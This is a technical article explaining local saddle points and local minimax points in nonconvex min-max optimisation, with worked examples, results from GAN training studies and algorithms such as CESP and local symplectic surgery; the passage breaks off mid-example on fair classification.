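# Local saddle points and local minimax points in nonconvex min-max games

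## What is a min-max game, and why does it matter who moves first?

In a min-max game, two players control different inputs of one function, f(x, y). The min-player chooses x to make the function's value small, while the max-player chooses y to make it large. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. Mathematicians have studied such games since the 1920s, mostly for functions whose simple shape leaves little doubt about what counts as a solution. Many functions in machine learning lack that shape, so researchers usually settle for a pair (x*, y*) that is optimal only among nearby choices, and they disagree about what "optimal" should mean here.

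There are two competing definitions of a local solution to a min-max game. At a local saddle point, neither player can gain from a small move if the opponent stays put. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, instead proposed the local minimax point, where the min-player cannot gain from a small move if the max-player then makes its best nearby reply. Both are local versions of older global definitions, which differ in whether the players choose at the same time or one after the other.

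### Payoffs, gradients and curvature

The function f is the payoff, which the min-player loses and the max-player gains. In general, x is a vector of n real numbers from a set X, and y is a vector of m real numbers from a set Y. When x and y are single numbers, f gives the height of a landscape over a plane. The min-player moves only east or west and tries to go down, while the max-player moves only north or south and tries to go up.

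The gradient of f collects its first derivatives and points in the direction of steepest increase. It has one part for each player, ∂f/∂x and ∂f/∂y. A stationary point is one where neither player can improve to first order. Without constraints on x and y, both parts of the gradient are zero there.

Second derivatives measure curvature, and they come in three blocks:

- A = ∂²f/∂x² is the curvature of f in the min-player's variables.
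- B = ∂²f/∂y² is the curvature of f in the max-player's variables.
- C = ∂²f/∂x∂y is the rate at which the min-player's slope changes as the max-player moves.

If x and y are single numbers, A, B and C are numbers too. Otherwise A, B and C are matrices, and we use definiteness in place of sign. A symmetric matrix M is positive definite, written M ≻ 0, if vᵀMv > 0 for every nonzero vector v, and negative definite, written M ≺ 0, if vᵀMv < 0 for every such v. The semidefinite versions, M ⪰ 0 and M ⪯ 0, also allow vᵀMv = 0. If A is positive definite at some point, f curves upwards there in every direction the min-player can move.

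A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, and concave if the line never runs above it. For a smooth payoff, convexity in x means A ⪰ 0 everywhere, and concavity in y means B ⪯ 0 everywhere. A game is convex-concave if it has both properties, nonconvex-concave if it is concave in y but not convex in x, and nonconvex-nonconcave if it has neither. The distinction matters because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a player who moves downhill cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

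### Choosing at the same time, or in turn

Suppose first that neither player sees the other's choice. The usual solution is then a global saddle point, a pair (x*, y*) with

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every x in X and every y in Y.

The left inequality means that the max-player has no better answer to x* than y*, and the right one means that the min-player has no better answer to y* than x*. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium. *Minimax* (Yu, 2021) warns that "saddle point" has a different meaning in calculus, where it is a stationary point at which f curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The origin is a saddle point of y² − x² in the calculus sense, but not of the game, because the min-player can lower the payoff by moving x either way. For x² − y², the origin is a saddle point in both senses.

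Now suppose that the min-player has to commit first, and that the max-player sees x before choosing y. The min-player is then the leader and the max-player the follower, and economists call the arrangement a Stackelberg game. A prudent leader judges each x by the worst that can follow. The function that records this is the global envelope:

φ(x) = max over y in Y of f(x, y).

Where no largest value exists, we use the least upper bound, which may be +∞. A global minimax point is a pair (x*, y*) in which x* minimises φ and y* maximises f(x*, y). The smallest value of φ is the minimax value of the game. If the max-player moves first, they maximise ψ(y) = min over x in X of f(x, y). The largest value of ψ is the maximin value, and a global maximin point is a pair (x*, y*) in which y* maximises ψ and x* minimises f(x, y*).

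Global saddle points and global minimax points have the same condition on y* but different conditions on x*. At a saddle point, the current payoff is no larger than f(x, y*) for every x, where f(x, y*) is the payoff if the min-player moves to x and the opponent stays at y*. At a minimax point, it only has to be no larger than φ(x), the payoff after the opponent responds optimally to x. Since φ(x) is never smaller than f(x, y*), every global saddle point is also a global minimax point.

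A global minimax point need not be a saddle point, so the global minimax condition is easier to meet. Jin and colleagues observe that a continuous payoff on compact (closed and bounded) sets always has a global minimax point but may have no saddle point. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example f(x, y) = (x − y)², with x and y both between 0 and 1. The min-player wants to match y, and the max-player wants to get away from x. If the min-player moves first, the best choice is x = 1/2, the max-player answers with 0 or 1, and the payoff is 1/4. If the max-player moves first, the min-player copies y and the payoff is 0. If they choose simultaneously, no pair is stable, because the max-player wants to change y whenever x = y, and the min-player wants to change x whenever x and y differ.

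### When the order makes no difference

Going second is never a disadvantage. For any x and y,

ψ(y) ≤ f(x, y) ≤ φ(x),

because ψ(y) is the smallest payoff available at that y and φ(x) the largest available at that x. The left end does not depend on x and the right end does not depend on y. Even the largest value of ψ therefore cannot exceed the smallest value of φ, which means that the maximin value never exceeds the minimax value. This fact, known as weak duality, holds for every payoff, convex or not.

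A global saddle point exists exactly when the two values are equal and the players can actually reach them, the min-player at some x* and the max-player at some y*. The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 9* takes only a few lines. If (x*, y*) is a saddle point, then

minimax value ≤ φ(x*) = f(x*, y*) = ψ(y*) ≤ maximin value,

and weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so all of these numbers coincide. For the other direction, let x* minimise φ and y* maximise ψ, and suppose the two values are equal. Then f(x*, y*) lies between ψ(y*) and φ(x*), which are the same number, so it equals both. No y can push the payoff above φ(x*) against x*, and no x can push it below ψ(y*) against y*. That is the definition of a saddle point.

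A saddle point requires the min-max and max-min values to be equal, and the players must also be able to reach them. With f(x, y) = e⁻ˣ on the whole plane, both values are 0, but no x brings the payoff down to 0, so the game has no saddle point. Saddle points are interchangeable. Yu notes that if (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both saddle points, then so are (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). All of them have the same payoff, so players who choose separately do not have to agree on which one to play.

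Minimax theorems give conditions under which the minimax and maximin values are equal. John von Neumann proved the first in 1928. His theorem, as restated in *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958), is that a saddle point exists if f is bilinear (linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed) and each player chooses from a finite-dimensional simplex, such as the set of probability distributions over a finite list of actions. Later mathematicians, including Sion, generalized the result. The version relevant here assumes that f is continuous and convex-concave, and that X and Y are convex and compact. The two values are then equal and a global saddle point exists, so it makes no difference who moves first.

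The theorem requires only one of the two sets to be compact for the values to be equal. If neither set is compact, the values can differ even for a linear payoff. For example, if f(x, y) = x + y and both players may choose any real number, the minimax value is +∞ and the maximin value is −∞.

Some games on unbounded sets are still well behaved, such as f(x, y) = xy on the whole plane. If x is not zero, the max-player can make xy as large as it likes, so φ(x) = +∞, while φ(0) = 0. The global minimax points are therefore all the pairs (0, y). By the same reasoning, the global maximin points are all the pairs (x, 0). The two lines cross at (0, 0), which is the only saddle point.

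### A game in which the order matters

Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, study what amounts to this bilinear game with two terms in x added:

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy, for all real x and y.

The new terms form a curve with valleys at x = −1 and x = 1 and a small hill at x = 0. The second derivatives are A = 3x² − 1, B = 0 and C = 1. Since A is negative near x = 0, the payoff is not convex in x. It is linear, and hence concave, in y, so the game is nonconvex-concave.

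If the min-player moves first, then for any x other than 0 the max-player can again make xy arbitrarily large, so φ(x) = +∞. At x = 0 every term is zero, so φ(0) = 0. The minimax value is therefore 0, and the global minimax points are all pairs (0, y), as in the bilinear game.

If the max-player moves first and chooses y = 0, the min-player minimizes x⁴/4 − x²/2, whose derivative x³ − x is zero at −1, 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 at x = 0 and 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4 at x = ±1, so ψ(0) = −1/4. For any nonzero y, the min-player can choose whichever of x = 1 and x = −1 has the opposite sign to y, which lowers the payoff to −1/4 − |y|. The max-player's only best choice is therefore y = 0. The maximin value is −1/4, and the global maximin points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

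The two values differ by 1/4, so the game has no global saddle point. We can also check this directly. An unconstrained saddle point must be stationary, which requires ∂f/∂y = x = 0 and ∂f/∂x = x³ − x + y = 0, and only the origin satisfies both. But the origin is not a saddle point, because A = −1 there and the min-player can lower the payoff from 0 to about −0.005 by moving to x = 0.1.

If the min-player moves first, it has to choose x = 0, the top of the hill, because at any other x the max-player can use y to raise the payoff. If it moves second, it can choose one of the valleys. The max-player has committed to y = 0 by then and may well regret it, since y = 10 would have raised the payoff at x = 1 from −1/4 to 9.75. The gap between the minimax and maximin values arises because the hill makes the payoff nonconvex in x, which violates a condition of the minimax theorem. Bounding the domain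 doesn't remove the gap. If both players must stay between −2 and 2, where the sets are compact, the minimax value is still 0 and the maximin value is still −1/4.

### Why global solutions are out of reach

Adversarial training and generative adversarial networks (GANs) are two reasons to study nonconvex games. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates adversarial training as a game in which x holds the weights of a classifier and y holds the small changes that an attacker makes to its inputs to raise its error. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduces GANs, in which a generator of artificial data competes with a discriminator trained to tell artificial samples from real ones. Because the players are neural networks, or act on one, the payoff is in general neither convex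 in x nor concave in y, and the minimax theorem no longer applies.

Min-max games are also harder to solve computationally without convex-concave structure. In a convex-concave game, an algorithm can find a global solution to within an error ε using a number of evaluations of f and its gradient that grows only polynomially with the dimension and log(1/ε). Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that this guarantee is lost even when the payoff does not depend on y, so that f(x, y) = g(x) for some nonconvex function g. Solving the game then means finding the global minimum of g, and no efficient method can do that, or even approximate the minimum value, for every g. Min-max games include this problem as a special case, so they cannot be easier.

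A continuous function on a compact set always has a minimum, but a nonconvex min-max game may have no saddle point. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient algorithm. This is true even when the payoffs are smooth and the saddle point only needs to be approximate.

A global minimax point exists on compact sets, but finding it requires solving one optimisation problem inside another. To evaluate φ at a single x, the leader has to solve the follower's whole maximisation problem, which is NP-hard in general when f is not concave in y. The leader then has to minimise φ, which is usually nonconvex. Zhang and colleagues add that φ can have kinks even when f is smooth, and kinks slow down optimisation methods. For example, if f(x, y) = xy with y between −1 and 1, then φ(x)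 = |x|, which has a kink at its minimum.

Such hardness results concern the worst case, and particular games can be easier. Mądry and colleagues searched for damaging changes to images by gradient ascent, restarting from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The local maxima they found lay far apart but had almost the same loss. This is good evidence that a local solution to the attacker's problem is often nearly as damaging as the best one gradient methods can find. As they acknowledge, it does not rule out much higher isolated maxima. It also concerns only the max-player's half of the game.

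In ordinary minimisation, the standard approach is to settle for a local solution. The definition of a local minimum is agreed, and gradient descent can find an approximately stationary point, where the slope is at most ε, in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². In games, a saddle point is easy to localise by requiring its two inequalities only for x near x* and y near y*. A minimax point is harder to localise because φ(x) depends on replies that may lie anywhere in Y, far outside the region that a local method explores. Zhang and colleagues note that replacing the follower's best reply with a locally best one also changes what it means for x* to be optimal.

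## What is a local saddle point, and why do many games have none?

A local saddle point meets the two inequalities of a global saddle point, but only against nearby choices. A pair (x*, y*) qualifies if there is some distance δ > 0 such that

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*)

for every x within δ of x* and every y within δ of y*. Many authors call such a pair a local Nash equilibrium.

In each inequality, one player again moves while the other stays fixed, so the test leaves out pairs in which both have moved. When x and y are single numbers, the tested pairs form a small cross on the map, with one arm running east–west and the other north–south.

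A player at a local saddle point may still do better by moving far away. For example, the origin is a local saddle point of x² − x⁴ − y², but the min-player could lower the payoff from 0 to −12 by moving to x = 2.

### Testing a point with derivatives

If neither player faces constraints, every local saddle point (x*, y*) is stationary. With the max-player fixed at y*, x* is a local minimum of f(x, y*), so ∂f/∂x is zero there, and the same reasoning gives ∂f/∂y = 0. On the boundary of a constrained set, the slope can be nonzero as long as it pushes the player against the boundary. *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) leaves boundary points out of its convergence analysis because they need a more general condition.

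For the second-order test, let the min-player move a small distance t in some direction v. The slope is zero, so

f(x* + tv, y*) ≈ f(x*, y*) + (t²/2) vᵀAv,

with an error much smaller than t². If vᵀAv is negative for some v, a small enough step lowers the payoff and the point is not a local saddle point. So A ⪰ 0 is necessary, and by the same argument so is B ⪯ 0. If instead A ≻ 0 and B ≺ 0 at a stationary point, the quadratic term outweighs the error in every direction, and the point is certainly a local saddle point. Jin and colleagues call it a strict local Nash equilibrium, and others call it a differential Nash equilibrium.

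A point that meets the necessary conditions but not the sufficient ones may or may not be a local saddle point. At the origin, both x⁴ − y⁴ and x³ − y² have A = 0 and B ⪯ 0. The first has a local saddle point there, but the second does not, because any negative x lowers the payoff. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, point out that almost all local saddle points, in a precise mathematical sense, are strict. They also describe the strict conditions as a kind of alignment, in which f curves upwards along the min-player's directions and downwards along the max-player's. The origin therefore meets these conditions for x² − y² but not for y² − x².

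The interaction block C appears in none of these conditions. If the min-player moves by u and the max-player by v, the payoff changes to second order by

½uᵀAu + uᵀCv + ½vᵀBv.

The saddle test always sets either u or v to zero, so the middle term vanishes. Whatever the value of c, the origin is therefore a local saddle point of ½x² + cxy − ½y² but not of −½x² + cxy − ½y². In the second game with c = 10, the min-player can lower the payoff from 0 to −0.005 by moving to x = 0.1, so the origin fails the test. But the max-player could then answer with y = 1 and raise the payoff to 0.495. The definition of a local minimax point, given in the next section, takes such replies into account.

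### Games without a local saddle point

Jin and colleagues use f(x, y) = sin(x + y) to show that even a smooth, bounded payoff may have no local saddle point. Both partial derivatives equal cos(x + y), so the stationary points are the points where x + y = π/2 + kπ for some integer k. Both A and B equal −sin(x + y).

- If k is even, the sine is 1 and A = B = −1. The min-player is on a crest and can go down on either side.
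- If k is odd, the sine is −1 and A = B = 1. The max-player is in a trough and can climb out on either side.

A local saddle point must be stationary, with A ≥ 0 and B ≤ 0. Every stationary point of the game violates one player's condition, so the game has no local saddle point.

The same reasoning applies if we replace the sine function with any function g of the sum x + y. Both players control this sum, but one wants to minimize g and the other wants to maximize it. At a local saddle point, x* + y* would have to be both a local minimum and a local maximum of g, which is only possible where g is constant nearby.

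Compact sets do not guarantee a local saddle point either. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek, 2026) gives the example (x − y)², where x and y are both between 0 and 1. The argument that ruled out a global saddle point in this game also rules out a local one, because it works for small moves too.

Failures like this have led researchers to look for first-order Nash equilibria, which are stationary points within the allowed set. These always exist if the payoffs are smooth and the sets are compact and convex. Moving each player a step in the direction that improves their payoff fastest, and then back to the nearest allowed point, defines a continuous map from the set of all pairs to itself. By Brouwer's theorem, this map has at least one fixed point, which is a first-order Nash equilibrium. However, the first-order condition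 ignores curvature. In the game (x − y)², the first-order equilibria are exactly the pairs with x = y, where the max-player has chosen the worst possible reply.

### Evidence from GANs

GANs provide most of the evidence on whether local saddle points are missing in practice. The generator is the min-player and the discriminator is the max-player. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, start from the well-known result that several standard GAN games have a global saddle point if the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. When the generator does so, the discriminator can do no better than give every sample the same score. Every generator gets the same payoff against that discriminator, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

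This result is of limited use, because a generator that exactly reproduces a finite training set has only memorised it. Designers also often restrict generators in ways that rule out a perfect copy. Farnia and Ozdaglar therefore studied a simple game in which the generator cannot match the data. The data follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ > 1 in every direction. The generator takes standard normal noise, multiplies it by a matrix that cannot stretch it, and adds a shift u, so its samples are always less spread out than the data.

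The argument is easiest to follow in one dimension, for the second-order Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator measures the squared distance needed to move one distribution onto the other. Let w be the standard deviation of the generated samples, between 0 and 1. Suppose that the discriminator is the best reply to the current generator, and then hold it fixed. From Farnia and Ozdaglar's formulas, the second derivative of the payoff in the generator's shift is

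1 − σ/w,

which is negative because w ≤ 1 < σ. Since the real data are more spread out, the discriminator gives better scores to samples far from the centre, and the generator gains by moving all its samples outwards in either direction. A therefore has a negative direction whichever generator we start from, including the one closest to the data.

Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that this type of GAN with a quadratic discriminator has no local saddle point. Their theorem rules out global saddle points for the original GAN with an unrestricted discriminator and for a one-dimensional first-order Wasserstein GAN. The result depends on how the generator fails to match the data. If the data have σ < 1 and the generator's spread cannot go below 1, then 1 − σ/w is positive, and they show that both Wasserstein games have an equilibrium even though the generator cannot match the data.

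They also trained three kinds of GAN on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA (faces), for 200,000 generator steps each. They then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator for up to 10,000 more steps. If training had ended at a local saddle point, small changes to the generator should not have lowered its loss. In all six experiments, the loss fell quickly and the images got much worse. This is good evidence that training had not ended at a local saddle point. However, the loss would also have fallen if the generator hadn't finished training, so the test does not show that the end points were stationary.

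Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, had already measured slopes and curvature directly. They trained two kinds of GAN, the non-saturating GAN (NSGAN) and a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty (WGAN-GP), on three datasets:

- 10,000 numbers drawn from a mixture of two normal distributions, with small networks;
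- MNIST, with a standard convolutional architecture;
- CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with a larger residual network.

At the best-performing points of training, the gradients were small, so the networks were close to stationary. Berard and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalues, by absolute value, of the matrix of second derivatives of each player's loss with respect to its own parameters. A clearly negative eigenvalue means that the player is not at a local minimum of its loss. They found such eigenvalues for the generator in every case, and also for the discriminator with NSGAN on CIFAR-10. Most of these points were still stable under the joint gradient dynamics, and the generators performed well.

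Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle. The ball would roll off a stationary saddle, but fast enough rotation keeps it at the centre. In a GAN, a change that would help the generator against a fixed discriminator can hurt it once the discriminator responds. The generator and discriminator in an NSGAN have different losses, so that game is not strictly zero-sum, but the WGAN-GP results support the same conclusion. Together the two studies show that successful GAN training often ends at a point that is not a local saddle point. They do not show that those networks have no local saddle points, which Farnia and Ozdaglar proved only for their simple game.

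### Proximal equilibrium

Farnia and Ozdaglar responded with a weaker requirement that gives the discriminator some room to reply. In the notation used here, they replace the payoff f with

f_λ(x, y) = max over y′ in Y of [ f(x, y′) − (λ/2)‖y′ − y‖² ],

where λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty for moving away from y. A λ-proximal equilibrium of f is a global saddle point of f_λ. They prove that this is equivalent to

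f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f_λ(x, y*) for every x and y.

The max-player's condition is the same as for a global saddle point. The min-player's condition is easier to meet, because the max-player may now respond to x, subject to a penalty scaled by λ. If λ = 0, there is no penalty and the equilibria are the global minimax points. As λ grows without limit, the penalty becomes too large for the max-player to respond, and only the global saddle points remain. Every equilibrium for a larger λ is also an equilibrium for a smaller one.

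Take −½x² + 2xy − ½y², which has no saddle point because A = −1. At y* = 0, the max-player's best penalised reply to x is 2x/(1 + λ), which gives

f_λ(x, 0) = −½x² + 2x²/(1 + λ).

This is never negative if λ ≤ 3, so the origin is a proximal equilibrium for those values of λ and no larger ones. The result differs from that of the saddle test because the saddle test ignores the interaction between the players.

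For Wasserstein GANs, Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that, under certain conditions, the generator closest to the data is part of a proximal equilibrium when λ is small enough and the distance compares the discriminators' slopes rather than their weights. They then repeated the freezing experiment with λ = 0.1. The loss and the images stayed roughly stable in five of the six cases. In the sixth, WGAN-GP on CelebA, the loss fell, but only about a third as far as before. A low λ makes this test easier to pass, so the results support viewing GANs as games with a leader more than they support any particular λ.

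On CIFAR-10, training on f_λ also raised the Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality, from 2.52 to 4.23 for one Wasserstein GAN and from 4.16 to 4.56 for a smaller version. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, because the method took 20 optimisation steps for the discriminator per generator step. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) adopted proximal equilibrium as a general notion of convergence for GANs.

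### Methods that settle only at local saddle points

Other researchers kept the local saddle point as the goal and blamed the algorithms for missing it. The usual method is gradient descent ascent (GDA), in which x steps down its gradient while y steps up its own. Every strict local saddle point attracts GDA if the steps are small enough, but so do some other points, as a later section explains. Adolphs, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Local Saddle Point Optimization*, give the example

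f(x, y) = 2x² + y² + 4xy + (4/3)y³ − (1/4)y⁴.

The game has three stationary points, and the only local saddle point is (−2 − √2, 2 + √2). From many starting points, GDA converges to the origin instead. B = 2 there, so the max-player is at a local minimum in its own variable. Adding random noise to the gradients does not help, because GDA returns to the origin after small disturbances.

Their method, CESP, adds a second step based on curvature. At each iteration it finds the most negative eigenvalue of A, if there is one, and moves x along the corresponding eigenvector in whichever direction does not go uphill. It also moves y along the eigenvector for the most positive eigenvalue of B, if there is one, in whichever direction does not go downhill. The length of each extra step is the size of the eigenvalue divided by 2ρ, where ρ bounds how fast the curvature can change. At the origin of the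 example, y moves by 1/ρ even though the gradient is zero, so CESP does not stop there. Near a strict local saddle point there are no such eigenvalues, and CESP reduces to GDA. If A and B are invertible at the local saddle points, these are the only points where CESP can stop.

CESP can estimate the eigenvectors without the full matrices A and B, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by A or B. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Weaker curvature requires more products, so directions whose curvature is only slightly wrong take the most computation to find. Adolphs and colleagues prove that if CESP converges, it ends at a local saddle point, but they do not prove that it converges. In their test on a small GAN, the smallest eigenvalue of A went to about zero, which violates the assumption behind that result. This also suggests that the strict case, though typical in theory,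 may be a poor guide to neural networks.

Local symplectic surgery, the method of Mazumdar and colleagues, works by removing the influence of C. Write z for the pair (x, y) and ω for the vector (∂f/∂x, −∂f/∂y), so that GDA moves along −ω. Near a stationary point z*, ω is approximately J(z − z*), where J has the blocks A and C in its top row and −Cᵀ and −B in its bottom row. The C blocks can make a point attractive even when A or B has the wrong sign. The method instead moves along

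−½(ω + JᵀJ⁻¹ω).

Near z*, the expression in brackets is approximately (J + Jᵀ)(z − z*). The blocks C and −C cancel, leaving only A and −B. A point then attracts the players only if A ≻ 0 and B ≺ 0, which are exactly the conditions for a strict local saddle point. The players also no longer spiral around it, because the remaining matrix is symmetric and so has real eigenvalues.

Inverting J would take far too much computation for a large network. Mazumdar and colleagues avoid it with an auxiliary vector that gradually approximates J⁻¹ω and updates faster than the players do. Each iteration then needs a few products of J or its transpose with a vector, so it takes a small multiple of the computation in a GDA step. In a two-dimensional game with four points that attract GDA, the idealised continuous version of the method reached only the three local saddle points. On a small GAN learning a mixture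 of eight normal distributions, local symplectic surgery found all eight, while GDA from the same start found only some. From another start, both found all eight. The method can still cycle or diverge, and if it diverges, we can't conclude that the game has no local saddle point.

In *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*, Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2024) know of only these two earlier methods with such a guarantee for unconstrained games, and neither guarantee includes a convergence rate. Their method, Discrete-time Nash Dynamics, also converges only to strict local saddle points, and near such a point the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Its formula contains the inverse of a matrix with one row for each of the two players' variables. The proof assumes that A, B and J are invertible at every stationary point.

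Mazumdar and colleagues justify their goal partly by saying that the optimal solution of a GAN is known to be a local Nash equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar's results show that this can be false when the generator cannot reproduce the data. Gupta and colleagues instead argue that the players in their games act simultaneously, which is a good reason to look for local saddle points in games without a leader. Jin and colleagues object that GANs and adversarial training do have a leader in their standard formulations, because the discriminator or attacker responds to a network that the other player has already chosen.

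## What is a local minimax point, and how does it relax the test for one player?

Unlike the saddle test, the definition of a local minimax point takes into account the max-player's replies, provided they stay close to y*. It does this with a local version of the global envelope φ.

Fix a pair (x*, y*) and a radius ε ≥ 0. The local envelope function is

φ_ε(x) = max over y in Y with ‖y − y*‖ ≤ ε of f(x, y).

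φ_ε(x) is the worst payoff the min-player can face after choosing x if the max-player stays within ε of y*. When ε = 0, the max-player cannot move, so φ₀(x) is f(x, y*), the function that the saddle test uses. When ε is large enough for the max-player to reach all of Y, φ_ε is the global envelope. Increasing ε can raise φ_ε(x) but never lower it, because the max-player keeps all its old replies and gains new ones.

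### Two forms of the definition

Zhang and colleagues call (x*, y*) a local minimax point if it meets two conditions:

- y* is a local maximiser of f(x*, y);
- x* is a local minimiser of φ_ε for every ε in some sequence of positive radii that shrinks to zero.

The condition on y* is the same as at a local saddle point, so only the min-player's test changes. "Local minimiser" means x* is at least as good as every x in some neighbourhood, which can differ for each ε. Zhang and colleagues interpret the second condition as a form of robust optimisation, in which the min-player knows only roughly where the opponent will be and prepares for the worst case within a small region around y*.

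Jin and colleagues had originally written the definition in a single line. They require a distance δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that for every positive δ ≤ δ₀

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ φ_h(δ)(x)

whenever x is within δ of x* and y is within δ of y*. Here φ_h(δ) is the local envelope with radius h(δ). The right inequality means that if the min-player moves by at most δ, the max-player has a reply within h(δ) of y* that keeps the payoff at f(x*, y*) or above. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*, call h the radius function. It may be much larger than δ, as long as it also goes to zero. Jin and colleagues show that it makes no difference if we also require h to be continuous or increasing.

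### Why the two forms agree

The proof relies on a lemma about larger radii. Suppose that y* is the best reply to x* among all replies within ε₀ of y*. If x* is a local minimiser of φ_ε for some ε ≤ ε₀, then it is also a local minimiser of φ_r for every r between ε and ε₀. To see why, take any x in the neighbourhood where x* minimises φ_ε. Then

φ_r(x) ≥ φ_ε(x) ≥ φ_ε(x*) = f(x*, y*) = φ_r(x*).

The first inequality holds because the max-player has more replies at radius r, and the second because x* minimises φ_ε. The two equalities hold because y* is the best reply to x* at both radii. The same neighbourhood of x* therefore also works for the larger radius.

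A point that passes the test for one sequence of radii shrinking to zero therefore passes it for every radius up to ε₀, since the sequence always contains a smaller radius. We can replace "some sequence" in the definition with "every sufficiently small positive ε". The lemma also shows that we can use balls, cubes or the regions defined by any other norm, because any such region around y* contains a small ball.

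Now suppose that a point meets the condition of Jin and colleagues, and choose any positive ε ≤ δ₀. Since h(δ) goes to zero, there is some δ with h(δ) ≤ ε. For every x within δ of x*,

φ_ε(x) ≥ φ_h(δ)(x) ≥ f(x*, y*) = φ_ε(x*),

so x* is a local minimiser of φ_ε.

For the other direction, take radii ε₁, ε₂, … that decrease to zero and do not exceed ε₀. For each n, x* minimises φ_εₙ over all x within some distance δₙ of x*. This remains true if we reduce δₙ, so let these distances also decrease to zero, with δ₁ ≤ ε₀. Set h(δ) = εₙ whenever δₙ₊₁ < δ ≤ δₙ. As δ goes to zero, n grows, so h(δ) goes to zero. Any x within δ of x* is also within δₙ, so φ_h(δ)(x) is at least f(x*, y*), as required. Jin and colleagues proved the equivalence for continuous payoffs, and Zhang and colleagues later proved it without assuming continuity.

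### Why preparing for the worst makes the test easier

The min-player's test is easier to pass when it guards against the worst nearby reply than when it assumes the opponent will stay put, even though guarding against that reply seems harder.

Replacing f(x, y*) with φ_ε(x) relaxes the min-player's test, which compares the payoff at x* with the payoff at its neighbours. The payoff at x* stays the same, because y* is already the best nearby reply to x*. The payoff at the neighbours can rise but not fall, and a higher payoff makes them less attractive to the min-player.

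Every local saddle point is therefore a local minimax point, by the same argument as for the global versions. For small ε and every x near x*,

φ_ε(x) ≥ f(x, y*) ≥ f(x*, y*) = φ_ε(x*),

so x* is a local minimiser of φ_ε. In the notation of Jin and colleagues, a local saddle point is a local minimax point with h(δ) = 0, where the max-player does not need to move at all. Zhang and colleagues allow only positive radii in their definition, partly to keep the two concepts apart.

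### A point that passes only the second test

Consider the payoff

f(x, y) = −(3/2)x² + 2xy − (1/2)y²

at the origin. If x = 0, the payoff is −(1/2)y², so y = 0 is the max-player's best reply. If y stays at 0, the payoff is −(3/2)x², which has a maximum at x = 0. The min-player gains by moving either way, so the origin is not a local saddle point.

Now let the max-player reply with any y between −ε and ε. For a given x, the payoff is a downward parabola in y with its peak at y = 2x. If |x| ≤ ε/2, the max-player can reach the peak, and the payoff is

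φ_ε(x) = −(3/2)x² + 4x² − 2x² = x²/2.

If |x| > ε/2, the peak is out of reach. The max-player then goes as far towards it as it can, to ε or −ε, and the payoff is

φ_ε(x) = −(3/2)x² + 2ε|x| − (1/2)ε² = (3/2)(|x| − ε/3)(ε − |x|).

The first bracket is positive in this range, so the envelope has the same sign as ε − |x|. As x moves away from 0, the envelope rises to ε²/6 at |x| = 2ε/3, returns to zero at |x| = ε and is negative beyond that. Since φ_ε(0) = 0 and the envelope is non-negative for |x| ≤ ε, x = 0 is a local minimiser of φ_ε for every positive ε, and the origin is a local minimax point.

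The table gives the payoff after the min-player moves to x and the max-player makes its best reply within ε of 0.

| x | ε = 0 (y frozen) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.00375 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.10 | −0.01500 | 0 | 0.00500 |
| 0.15 | −0.03375 | −0.00875 | 0.00625 |
| 0.20 | −0.06000 | −0.02500 | 0 |

At x = 0.05, the payoff is the same for ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 because the best reply, y = 0.1, is available for both. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to restate the definition for smooth, unconstrained games in which B is invertible. At a local minimax point of such a game, the max-player has a single best nearby reply y(x) to each x near x*. This reply solves ∂f/∂y = 0 and changes smoothly with x. For any fixed ε, φ_ε(x) equals f(x, y(x)) once x is close enough to x*, so x* only has to be a local minimiser of that one function. In the example, y(x) = 2x and the function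 is x²/2. A later section turns this condition into a test on the Schur complement, a matrix built from A, B and C.

Ma and colleagues give an example with constraints, based on fair classification, where the min-player trains a classifier to keep the largest of several categories' losses small. In their example there are two losses, ℓ₁(x) = x − x³ and ℓ₂(x) = −x³. The max-player puts a weight y between 0 and 1 on the first loss and 1 − y on the second, so the payoff is

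yℓ₁(x) + (1 − y)ℓ₂(x) = xy − x³.

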